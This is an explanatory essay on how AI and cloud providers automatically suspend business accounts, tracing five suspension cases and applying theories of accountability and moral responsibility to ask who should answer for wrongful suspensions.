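# Who answers when an automated system suspends a business that depends on it

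## How automated suspensions work and what accountability means

Companies that sell AI models, cloud computing or a place on an online marketplace write rules for their customers and enforce them largely with software. When a customer seems to have broken a rule, the provider can issue a warning, restrict the account, suspend it or terminate it. Each of these is an enforcement decision. A suspension cuts off access but the provider can reverse it, while a termination is meant to be permanent. An organisation-wide suspension cuts off every user of a business at once.

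Much of this enforcement hits fraudsters and spammers, and few people object to it. The problem is wrongful suspensions, in which the account had not broken the rules. These do the most damage to dependent businesses, meaning those that would lose income or stop working if the provider cut them off. The staff these businesses manage to reach often cannot reverse the decision, and it can be hard to find out who can.

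### From signal to restored access

Microsoft describes the process in some detail for Azure OpenAI, which lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. First, software reads what the customer's users type and what the model returns, and sorts harmful material by category and severity. Other providers look beyond this text. When Google decides whether an advertiser has broken its rules, it also considers user complaints, consumer reviews and warnings from regulators.

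The provider's staff choose the signals. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the team responsible combines specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Customers have little influence at this stage, but a business that builds a product on Claude can attach an identifier to each of its users. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* explains that these identifiers let the company pinpoint violations more precisely. Without them, the provider may be unable to tell an abusive user from the business serving that user.

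Microsoft's system then turns the signals into a score based on how often harmful material appears, how severe it is and whether the pattern looks intentional. Repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, known as "jailbreaking", raise the score. Flagged material may go to a second review, which another AI model does by default. A Microsoft employee might step in if that review falls short of a confidence threshold in a complex case, or if no automated review is available. The employee can confirm or correct the finding within Microsoft's existing guidelines.

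Customers with confidential data can apply to have human review switched off, though Microsoft warns them that detection may then be less accurate. Its newer documentation, from October 2025, adds that automated review may continue for these customers and that Microsoft can still limit their access if there are signs of severe or recurring abuse. So a business that opts out of human review can lose its account without any Microsoft employee having reviewed its activity.

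A threshold turns the score into an action. Microsoft discloses neither the threshold nor who chose it. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for companies that build their own moderation tools, shows why that choice matters. Its sample code grades each message from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk), and the guide suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and sending users with many medium-risk ones to a person. Regrading a message from 2 to 3 can therefore change who decides. Whoever controls the threshold can alter thousands of outcomes at once, while an agent answering one customer's complaint gets involved only after the threshold has been applied.

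The provider then notifies the customer. Microsoft sends an email, and the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google gives advertisers at least seven days' warning before suspending them for repeat violations, but no warning for violations it classes as "egregious". Google's email lists the violations and links to an appeal form. A notice that names the rule broken, the facts relied on and the ways to object is called a statement of reasons. The provider writes the template and decides how much evidence to include, subject to any legal requirements.

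The provider also runs the appeal. Google gives advertisers at least six months to appeal, but it may decline to process appeals from those who file too many. Some advertisers must first verify their identity, and they can't appeal if they fail three times. Google reinstates accounts only in "compelling circumstances", such as a mistake. If no appeal succeeds, the advertiser loses access permanently, so the suspension becomes a termination.

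The person who answers the customer may not be involved in any of these steps. Le (2026), a customer using free startup credits, complained on a Microsoft forum in May that they had been unable to deploy any model for several days after a warning about suspicious activity. A moderator relayed the product team's finding that abuse detection had temporarily blocked the account's Azure OpenAI resource.

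Providers can also let customers review automated flags themselves. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that sends automated flags to an eligible business's own reviewers, without an Anthropic employee needing to look at them. Anthropic did not say in that announcement who decides on a suspension if those reviewers think a flag is wrong.

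### Rules, classifiers and language models

Scoring software comes in several kinds, which fail and are corrected in different ways. One kind is a fixed rule, a condition that someone has written down. Under Google's strike system, for example, an advertiser gets no strike for a first violation, a three-day account hold for the first strike, a seven-day hold for the second, and a suspension for the third. Anyone can check whether Google applied the rule properly, and Google can change it by editing a line.

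Engineers train a classifier on many past cases labeled with the right answers, and it learns to score new ones. Google models its enforcement AI on human reviewers' decisions and adds their later reviews to the training data, so a habitual mistake among reviewers can pass into the model. Because the classifier has no written rule to edit, correcting the mistake takes new training data or a different score threshold.

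A language model, such as Claude or GPT, can assess a text against a policy supplied as written instructions. Engineers can change the model's behaviour by rewriting those instructions. The model can also give a written reason when instructed to, as in Anthropic's sample code. But that reason is also model output, so a reviewer still has to check it against the account's records.

In practice, companies combine different kinds of automated checks. Anthropic uses Claude models that it calls classifiers, either prompted or specially trained for the task. It also compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material, which is closer to a fixed rule. A single Azure OpenAI case can pass through classifiers, hand-written heuristics and a language model.

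Customers rarely learn which of these acted. The European Union requires more disclosure than most jurisdictions. Its Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to file their statements of reasons in a public database. But the sample entry in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to filing, records only whether detection and decision were automated, with no field for the kind of technology. The field that marks an account as a business is optional. The front page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 43% of decisions over six months in 2026 as fully automated. That figure would include decisions made by both keyword filters and language models, and it is a poor guide to account suspensions because the most common restrictions disable or remove content.

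The free-text fields do not supply the missing information. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) examined 1.58 billion entries from eight large platforms and traced a spike on May 10, 2024 to a mass suspension of TikTok accounts. TikTok's entries were so generic that the researchers could not determine the reason for the suspension.

Asking a bank directly may not reveal whether an algorithm closed an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* describes an investigation into the account closures of a small remittance business in Valencia. The bank first denied using AI to enforce closures. When reporters confronted it with its own compliance documents, it said that algorithms were involved but a person always had the final say. The reporters could not establish whether an algorithm had caused the closures. A business that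 blames "the AI" for its suspension may be right but will seldom be able to prove it, so it is safer to call the suspension "automated".

### Why providers automate

The most obvious reason for automation is volume. Platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons in those six months of 2026, or about 21 million a day. AI companies handle fewer cases, but still too many for people to manage alone. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

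Abuse also happens quickly, and some of it involves stolen credentials. If Google detects an intruder trying to get into an advertiser's account, it temporarily suspends the account to prevent unauthorised charges, and a delay would hurt the advertiser. Automation seems to speed up enforcement. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a study of moderation under the Digital Services Act, found that automated moderation was associated with faster enforcement and manual moderation with longer delays. This is a correlation, and it may arise because platforms leave the harder cases to people.

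Automated moderation also costs far less than human review. Anthropic's moderation guide estimates that checking a billion short posts a month would cost $3,610 with its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and $180,500 with the larger Claude Opus 5. Anthropic sells these models, and the estimate leaves out engineering, appeals and the cost of mistakes. Even so, human reviewers spending ten seconds on each post would need about 2.8 million hours, roughly a month's work for 17,000 people.

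Even when automated checks are inexpensive, people still have to review what the software flags. The compliance chief of La Banque Postale, a French bank, told AlgorithmWatch that between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris alone assess automated compliance alerts for the banks. A provider that skips human review saves most of the money that checking would require, but the customers it wrongly suspends bear much of the resulting harm.

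### Why a business cannot simply leave

Switching cloud providers is hard, so providers are under less pressure to correct wrongful suspensions than they would be if customers could easily leave. The *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Low switching can mean that customers are satisfied, but the investigation also found real barriers. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out, their services differ enough to be hard to substitute, and staff trained on one cloud lack the skills for another. Using several clouds at once would reduce the harm from a suspension, but few small and medium-sized customers do so.

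Amazon and Microsoft have made voluntary commitments on egress fees and interoperability in the UK, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*. These should make a planned move to another provider cheaper, but they help less once a business has been suspended, because it may no longer be able to reach the data it wants to move.

Marketplace sellers depend on the platform for customers and income. Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* estimates that Amazon accounts for 70% of marketplace commerce in the United States. In the same firm's 2026 survey, only 24% of the sellers most frustrated with Amazon's fees were reducing Amazon's share of their revenue, while 42% were increasing it. In Marketplace's *Amazon is remaking small businesses in its own image, report says*, the researcher Moira Weigel said that sellers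 she interviewed wanted to diversify but could not do without Amazon because it was so dominant.

Opening a new account with the same provider does not solve the problem either. Google warns that it may suspend any new accounts the advertiser tries to create, as well as accounts related to the suspended one.

### What accountability requires

A business that can neither leave nor get an answer has a complaint about accountability. People use that word loosely, but the political scientist Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning that is easier to test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body such as a court. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

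Bovens thought the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. Not every case has to end in a penalty, and the forum need not be the one to impose it. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still secure redress. Transparency alone is not enough, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A provider that publishes its ban totals twice a year may still answer to no one for any of the bans. A provider can also employ many conscientious people and lack the mechanism of accountability. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of conscientious officials and organisations.

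An invented case shows how each part of accountability can be missing. A twelve-person bookkeeping firm reads invoices and drafts client letters through one AI provider's business account. On a Monday morning, nobody at the firm can log in. The provider's email cites a breach of the usage policy but gives no details, so the firm has no explanation of which invoice or employee set off the suspension. Support replies that the system made the decision. Engineers trained the classifier, a manager set the threshold and a policy team wrote the rule, but none of them answers for the result, so the firm cannot find the actor. The support agent can see the account's status but cannot question any of those people, so the firm has not reached a forum.

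Suppose the provider also has an appeals team. If its reviewers see only the score that triggered the suspension, they can repeat the finding but have no basis for judging it. Even if they open the invoices, find the mistake and restore the account after nine days, the provider may face no consequences. It may not tell the manager who set the threshold or compensate the firm, and the same classifier can lock out another bookkeeper the following week.

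Even though the firm has its account back, an accountability gap remains because a decision did harm and no one with power over it had to answer for it. Theories of responsibility disagree about who should have answered. Bovens's definition of accountability does not settle this question, and he wrote it for European public institutions, which already answer to parliaments, courts and auditors. A suspended business has a forum to which the provider must answer only where a statute, a contract or the provider's own procedures create one.

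## Tracing five suspensions: who decided and who could reverse them

To find where accountability failed in a real suspension, it helps to ask what suspended the account, whether a person reviewed the decision first, what reason the provider gave and whom the business could reach. It also helps to ask who could reverse the suspension, how long the reversal took, what the business lost and what the provider explained afterwards. Different answers point to different remedies. For example, a better-written notice won't help a business much if it can reach only staff without override authority, which is the power to reverse the system's decision without asking anyone else.

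The five cases below date from December 2025 to May 2026. Most of the evidence comes from what customers posted or told reporters. The providers confirmed some of it in notices, emails and public statements.

These cases are not a representative sample. A suspension usually becomes news because it was large or the customer had an audience, and customers who broke the rules have less reason to publicise theirs. Three of the cases involve Anthropic, which bans millions of accounts, so they are too few to estimate its error rate from. The cases also don't show that Anthropic and Google make more mistakes than other companies, since similar disputes have arisen over Meta's account bans and Uber's driver deactivations. Publicity may also have sped up some of the reversals, in which case a less visible business would typically wait longer.

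### Wicked Design: the account came back without most of its data

Tom Hoffman is the CEO of Wicked Design, a Swiss cybersecurity company. In December 2025 he learned from an automated message that Anthropic had closed his firm's whole account over unspecified policy violations, according to Computerworld's *Using AI to automatically cancel customers?*. Hoffman posted about it on LinkedIn and alerted his contacts at Anthropic. One of them, the head of product legal, replied that the issue was under internal review.

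Within a day Anthropic reinstated the account and sent a second notice. It wrote that an automated system had disabled the account and that, after further investigation, it believed this was an error. Providers in these cases rarely confirm both that software acted and that the result was wrong. But in the passage that Computerworld quoted, Anthropic did not tell Hoffman which rule the system had applied, what it had misread, or who had allowed software to disable a whole company's account.

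When Hoffman logged in, most of the company's projects and data were missing (80%, by his account). An automated support reply expressed sympathy but gave no clear way to recover them. Computerworld remarked that the statement about "no way to restore" apparently did not apply if someone paid, so the data may still have existed even though he couldn't access it.

Restoring an account and restoring its contents can therefore be separate tasks. Someone at Anthropic had the authority to restore the account, but Hoffman had not found anyone who would restore its contents. A provider that records this case as closed within a day would miss most of the damage. According to Computerworld's article, roughly 47% of chief information officers worldwide admit having no plan for an unexplained suspension by a core cloud or AI provider.

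### Antigravity: support could not reverse what Google later reversed in bulk

In February 2026 Google cut off many users of Antigravity, its AI coding app. Most of the complaints came from individual developers, and it is unclear how many ran businesses that depended on the app. But the case shows unusually clearly how little support staff may be able to do, because a customer published the staff's written refusal to restore access and Google then restored the accounts.

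Many of the users had connected their Antigravity logins to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, so it could use Google's Gemini models on their subscriptions. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote on X that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service and that Google had needed a way to shut these users out quickly, VentureBeat reported. Mohan conceded that some of them had not known they were breaking the terms. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google blocked accounts that mostly did not use Antigravity itself, and in many cases more than 90% of their traffic came through other tools.

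Many of these suspensions were therefore not wrongful, at least if Google's terms already prohibited the practice. The users mainly objected that Google had not warned them and that nobody could tell them how to get back in. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Aminreza_Khoshbahar described losing access to a $249-a-month subscription for three days without a reply from support. Someone answering for Google recommended the feedback tool inside the app, but a user who could not log in could not reach it.

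Google Cloud support sent one of the other customers in the thread to Google One, which handles personal subscriptions, and Google One sent them back. Another reported that Google One staff had blamed a known bug and then referred the case to support for Android developers. After three weeks, support told one user, based on an investigation by the product engineering team, that the violation fell under a "zero tolerance policy" and that support was "unable to reverse the suspension". The user pasted this reply into the thread, so it does not have the same standing as a public statement by Google.

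On February 27, Google announced on X that it was welcoming back everyone whose Antigravity account it had restricted for using third-party tools (reproduced in DeepakNess, 2026, *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*). A later post in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* described a "system-wide automated unban", and some users there reported regaining access, one after two weeks.

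So when support wrote that it could not reverse the suspension, the obstacle was Google's policy or support's own permissions. Someone else at Google could restore every affected account at once. Customers knew of Mohan, who had publicly explained the decision, but the support desks gave them no way to appeal to Mohan's team.

Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. Users later described a form that required them to acknowledge the rule about third-party tools. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a paying customer complained that the form had a checkbox but no field for explaining the circumstances. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, another customer reported submitting the form several times without getting a response.

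The subscriber who posted *Appeal* assumed that OpenClaw had caused the suspension, acknowledged the policy on the form and regained access in three days. A second suspension followed, which the subscriber blamed on an extension that automatically sent messages to reset a usage quota. That diagnosis may also be wrong, and a customer who has to guess the cause can easily promise to stop doing something that didn't lead to the suspension. Because the form only asks for a promise, it also gives Google no chance to learn that it has misjudged an account.

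Google and its users also disagreed about how much access the users had lost. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut access only to Antigravity, while some users claimed to have lost their entire Google accounts. Both could be right, because a separate Google system may have disabled the account of one person DeepakNess described, who had connected Gmail to OpenClaw without using Antigravity's servers. In *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*, a discussion of Google's announcement, one commenter thought the risk to Gmail made such services too dangerous to use with a main account.

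That fear returned in November. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported that a developer had lost an entire Google account while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity. Millions saw his post, a Google DeepMind employee promised a fix, and Google restored the account within a day. The company called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to systems that look for hijacked accounts. It added that it normally responds to misuse of Antigravity or Gemini by warning the user first and disabling only that service. That penalty is much narrower than many developers had feared, but the policy would not protect someone whom the anti-hijacking system flags by mistake. Sharma pointed out that most people in that position have only the appeal form.

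### Belo: staff had reviewed the finding

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine company that offers international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* published the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signals of usage policy violations and that its team had reviewed them to validate the findings. Anthropic did not identify the violation.

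This is the only one of the five cases in which the provider said that people had reviewed the finding before it acted. Yet Anthropic later restored the accounts. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that it did so more than 15 hours after a complaint on X by Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, had gone viral. In its email, Anthropic said it had investigated the appeal, and it apologised for the inconvenience. Molina concluded that the suspension was apparently a false positive. Anthropic would be unlikely to apologise and restore 60 accounts if it still believed the violation was real.

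A mistake could have gone uncaught in several ways. The reviewers may have confirmed only that the signals were present, without checking whether Belo had broken a rule. They may have had the full context and misjudged it. Or the sentence about review may be standard wording that Anthropic sends whether or not its staff have reviewed the case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* presumed that the email was automated, though an automated email can follow a real review.

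Each possibility needs a different remedy. Reviewers who see only signals need access to the underlying activity, and those who misjudge it need better guidance or more time. If the sentence is standard wording, Anthropic should send it only when someone has reviewed the case. Belo could not determine from the notice which of these had happened, so it could not tell Anthropic what to look at again.

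Molina objected that Belo could appeal only by filling in a Google Form, and NDTV quoted Molina calling this "very bad UX and customer service". After Anthropic restored access, Molina credited Twitter. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Anthropic's email referred to an appeal, which the company might have upheld without the publicity.

During the suspension, Belo's staff could not use their chat histories or the integrations they had built around Claude. The company also had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina told followers that switching would mean losing those histories and processes.

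*Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, also describes the suspension as a mistake. But its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### An agricultural firm: one decision, dozens of separate notices

That same month, staff at an American agricultural technology company found emails on a Monday morning saying that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because it consists of posts by people who said they worked for the company, and of websites that summarised those posts.

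*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post by an employee, alpinisme, put the number of users at about 70. An AI-generated summary of a Reddit post, published by gentic.news (2026), put it at about 110. The two posts share so many details that they probably describe the same company. BestHub attributed the Reddit post to the company's founder, which might explain the different count, but it might equally be a mistake.

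According to the employee's account, Anthropic's email addressed alpinisme personally and linked to a form for an individual appeal. Alpinisme first suspected phishing, then checked recent activity for anything that might have caused a ban. Colleagues realised that the whole organisation had lost access only when they compared notes on Slack. Anthropic had not warned the organisation's account administrators either.

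Although the suspension was one decision about the whole business, each employee got what looked like a decision about their own conduct, and none of them could have explained what the company as a whole had done. The administrators were the obvious people to look into it, but they had lost their accounts too. Staff submitted the form and were still waiting more than a day later.

Meanwhile, according to the summaries, Anthropic continued to charge for the company's API account, which lets a customer's own software use Claude. The summaries do not make clear whether the API still worked. gentic.news listed the account among those suspended, whereas BestHub described charges continuing to accrue on it. The company was either running up costs that its administrators could not monitor or paying for a service it could not use. In either case, Anthropic's suspensions and billing seem to have been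 poorly coordinated.

Index.vn reported that the company had received no official response. Some commenters guessed, without evidence, that sensitive terms in the company's work had triggered the system, and others suspected, also without evidence, that Anthropic was short of computing resources. The company may have broken a rule. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was wrongful, and the company does not know what it would need to change.

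### Railway: twenty minutes to reverse, eight hours to recover

Railway runs other companies' software online, partly on its own hardware and partly on rented cloud servers. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account Railway used to run its live service. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), which gives Railway's version, attributes the suspension to an automated action that affected many Google Cloud accounts and states that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand.

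Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers identified the suspension at 22:19. At 22:22 Railway filed an urgent ticket and contacted its account manager at Google, and by 22:29 it had regained access to the account. The report also gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, which cannot be right if engineers had already identified it at 22:19. If the suspension caused the first failures, the reversal took about 20 minutes.

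This shows that someone at Google could override the automated action quickly, but not that an ordinary customer could have found that person. The Stack reported that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud. Even so, Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, quoted Railway engineer Angelo Saraceno, who called the company's Google contacts "confused" and complained that Google's support team took an hour to engage. That delay is hard to reconcile with a restoration at 22:29, unless the account manager or another Google employee acted before the support team did.

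After Railway got its account back, its machines were still stopped and its disks still inaccessible. All the disks were ready by 23:54, but networking did not return until about 01:30, and Railway was still restoring customers' software hours later. It counted the outage as lasting about eight hours, until 06:14.

The damage also spread beyond Google's servers. Railway's network relied on machines in Google Cloud for a list of where each customer's software was running. Other parts of the network kept temporary copies. When the copies expired, customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on Railway's own hardware became unreachable even though it was still running. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* put the number of users at 3 million and noted that they could not retrieve their database backups during the outage. One customer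 reported an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure.

Railway took full responsibility for the design that had let one provider's action bring down its whole platform, and said it would keep Google Cloud only as a backup. This addressed its customers' complaint about the dependency, but Railway could not tell them why Google had suspended the account.

Google had issued no public explanation when InfoQ published its report. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) later gave one without naming its source: Google Cloud had identified a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users about possible lock-outs. Railway maintained that it had received no warning. Both accounts could be true if Google warned other customers but not Railway, or if a warning never reached the right person there.

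The mining report also suggests how an innocent company could look guilty. Railway runs code that its customers upload, so mining by one customer might look like mining by Railway. Saraceno suspected that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule, but neither company has published evidence of what triggered the suspension, and InfoQ reported that Railway had done nothing to cause it.

Google has been more open about a different kind of failure. In 2024 it deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and later explained that its operators had left a parameter blank, as The Stack recalled. Publishing that cause carried little risk, whereas explaining in detail how it detects abuse could help abusers avoid detection. But Google could still tell Railway privately which activity it had misread, or confirm publicly that it had made a mistake.

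### Comparing the five cases

The businesses that regained access within a day knew someone at the provider or attracted public attention. Railway had an account manager, Hoffman had contacts at Anthropic and an audience on LinkedIn, and Molina had an audience on X. The agricultural firm's staff mentioned only a form, and they were still waiting. Five cases cannot establish that connections led to the faster reversals, but a provider could use its own records to compare how long reversals take for customers who only file an appeal and for those who also reach an employee some other way. If there is a large gap between similar cases, the formal appeal process is not working as it should.

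In the notices and statements described above, neither Anthropic nor Google named a person with the authority to reverse a suspension. The table includes the source of a claim where the source affects how much to trust it.

| Question | Wicked Design | Antigravity | Belo | Agricultural firm | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What acted? | An automated system, according to Anthropic | A mass block on accounts using outside tools; method not stated | Automated systems and then staff, according to Anthropic | Unknown | An automated action, according to Railway |
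| Did a person review it first? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, according to Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |
| What reason did the provider give? | Unspecified policy violations | A breach of the terms of service | Usage policy violations, with no details | A policy violation, according to BestHub | None in advance, according to Railway |
| Whom could the customer reach? | Head of product legal; automated support | Several support desks | An appeal form | An appeal form | An account manager; later, support |
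| Who reversed it? | Anthropic; person unknown | Google, in bulk, after support had refused | Anthropic's Safeguards Team | No reversal reported | Google; person unknown |
| How long did it take? | Less than a day | About two weeks for some users | More than 15 hours after the CTO's post spread | Still waiting after more than a day | About 20 minutes for the account, eight hours for the service |
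| What did the customer lose? | 80% of projects and data, according to the CEO | Access to a paid service; some users reported losing whole Google accounts | Access for more than 60 people, including to histories and integrations | Access for 70 or 110 people; charges reportedly continued | Service for a platform with 3 million users |
| What did the provider explain later? | That it was an error, but not the cause | That outside tools had overloaded the service | An apology; no cause reported | Nothing reported | No public statement; an unattributed report of mining abuse |

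## Naming who answers for a suspension

A provider has to trace the decision to suspend an account back through its staff before it can name the person who answers for it. The invented bookkeeping firm that lost its account for nine days shows how, with a few added details.

### Five people, one suspension

The provider bans customers from using its model to process stolen financial data. In January two accountants complain that the wording seems to cover ordinary invoices, but the policy manager who owns the rule leaves it alone. In March, during a wave of fraud, the employee who owns the detection model and its threshold lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. That employee's team has checked 200 business accounts that the new threshold would catch and found that 60 had broken no rule. Most of the 60 belong to accountants and payroll companies. The summary for the responsible executive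 mentions only the extra fraud caught.

One Sunday evening, the bookkeeping firm uploads 300 invoices full of names and bank account numbers, and the classifier scores the upload at 0.86. A reviewer sees the score and five excerpts and confirms the finding in under two minutes. The software then suspends the whole firm. The executive authorised it to do so two years ago, when most customers were individuals. On Monday a support agent forwards the firm's explanation to the appeals queue, where it waits for a week.

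In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for situations like this, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He thought it a mistake to solve the problem by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) instead tests whether something each person did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether they could have acted otherwise or were prevented by ignorance or compulsion. The table applies these two tests to the firm's suspension.

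| Role | What they knew | What they could change | What they can fairly be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who authorised automation | That the system would make mistakes, but not the test result | Whether software may suspend whole organisations; the budget for review | Never asking how many innocent businesses it would suspend |
| Owner of the rule | That two accountants had found the wording too broad | The wording and its exceptions | Leaving the wording alone after the complaints |
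| Owner of the model and threshold | That 60 of the 200 accounts had broken no rule | The threshold, the training data and the launch date | Launching without protecting those accounts, and leaving them out of the summary |
| Reviewer | The score and five excerpts | Whether to confirm the finding or escalate it | Confirming it if the excerpts left real doubt, but not the missing context |
| Support agent | The account's status and the firm's explanation | Whether to forward the explanation | Nothing, having forwarded it |

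The threshold owner bears the most responsibility, because they knew about the problem and could have prevented it. Thompson rejects the defence that anyone in that job would have lowered the threshold during a fraud wave, because it would excuse everyone who could have held the job and leave nobody responsible. A better defence is that a higher threshold would have let more criminals through. That might justify the change, but not hiding the resulting harm from the executive.

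An executive who did not know the test result may still be to blame. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be negligent without foreseeing the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. Anyone who lets software cut off whole businesses should expect it to cut off some innocent ones and should ask how many. If the executive had asked and the threshold owner had lied, most of the blame would shift to the threshold owner.

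The reviewer might say, "I had no choice." According to Thompson, this excuse usually means that the person disliked the available options. The reviewer could have escalated the case, but if the review team's manager penalises people for escalating, that manager shares the blame.

Describing the harm precisely also helps. No one person is solely to blame for the firm losing nine days of work, because too many things caused it. But one person lowered the threshold knowing the change would catch accountants, and whoever runs the appeals queue let the firm's explanation wait for a week.

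The individual faults may still look small beside the damage. The firm might lose its largest client because several people each made a fairly ordinary mistake. Thompson concedes that this often happens in large organisations. He proposes appointing someone in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if that person neglects the task.

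### Whether machine learning leaves nobody responsible

Thompson's tests work only if people can foresee and control what their organisation does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this condition. He described an office lift that learns from traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them, and called this the responsibility gap.

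The bookkeeping firm's case only partly fits that description. Nobody could have predicted that these 300 invoices would score 0.86, and perhaps nobody can fully explain the score afterwards. But the threshold owner did predict that the system would suspend innocent accountants. A classifier that engineers retrain only between releases is also easier to control than Matthias's lift, because they can test each version before using it.

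One of Matthias's own examples, software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, supports the same conclusion. Its makers designed it to rarely miss a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias thought the programmer could not justly be held responsible for these errors if everyone knew the machine's limits. That may be right, but the programmer still decided which kind of error to risk and can explain why. A provider makes a similar choice when it sets a threshold, although the customers harmed by its false alarms may not know the threshold exists.

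Companies can also make responsibility harder to find than it needs to be. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, identified in 1996: the problem of many hands, treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

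Statistical software makes the excuse about bugs more persuasive. If the provider knows that 2% of its suspensions are wrongful, it can tell the bookkeeping firm that a few errors are unavoidable and that the system is performing as expected. Cooper and colleagues object that a margin of error results from human decisions. They also point out that a company can call one mistake a bug and, if that excuse fails, say that the system as a whole is working to specification.

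Several philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that some of the harms these machines cause are blameless and that the blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the more important question is whether a machine's risks are morally acceptable.

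In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. His argument starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he took every care. For Kiener, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it. When an autonomous vehicle crashes, those people could include its engineers, testers, regulators and users.

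The critics are more convincing about blame, at least for account suspensions, because people write the rules, choose the thresholds and decide what the software may do unsupervised. Kiener's account also explains why the bookkeeping firm deserves an answer even if everyone at the provider was careful. But when a duty falls on a dozen people, each can easily leave it to the others, and the firm cannot make any of them reply. Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is difficult to deal with in practice.

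Part of Matthias's concern remains, because the provider may be unable to explain why the invoices scored 0.86. But the firm mainly needs to know why the provider let such a score shut down a business, and people can explain that. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the term "responsibility gap" is defective and that two concepts should replace it, one about knowledge and one about control. An accountability gap, as defined earlier, is a different problem. It can exist even when everyone agrees who is to blame, if nobody can make that person answer.

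### The staff who deliver the decision

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had only limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, headlines blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room gave them misleading information, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters.

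At the provider, the reviewer is the most likely crumple zone. If the bookkeeping firm's story reached the newspapers, the provider could blame "human error" in its review team and promise more training, while keeping the threshold at 0.80 and still showing reviewers only five excerpts. Elish notes that operators do not take the blame for every failure. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators could not have known that it was malfunctioning, and the blame went to the software and the manufacturer.

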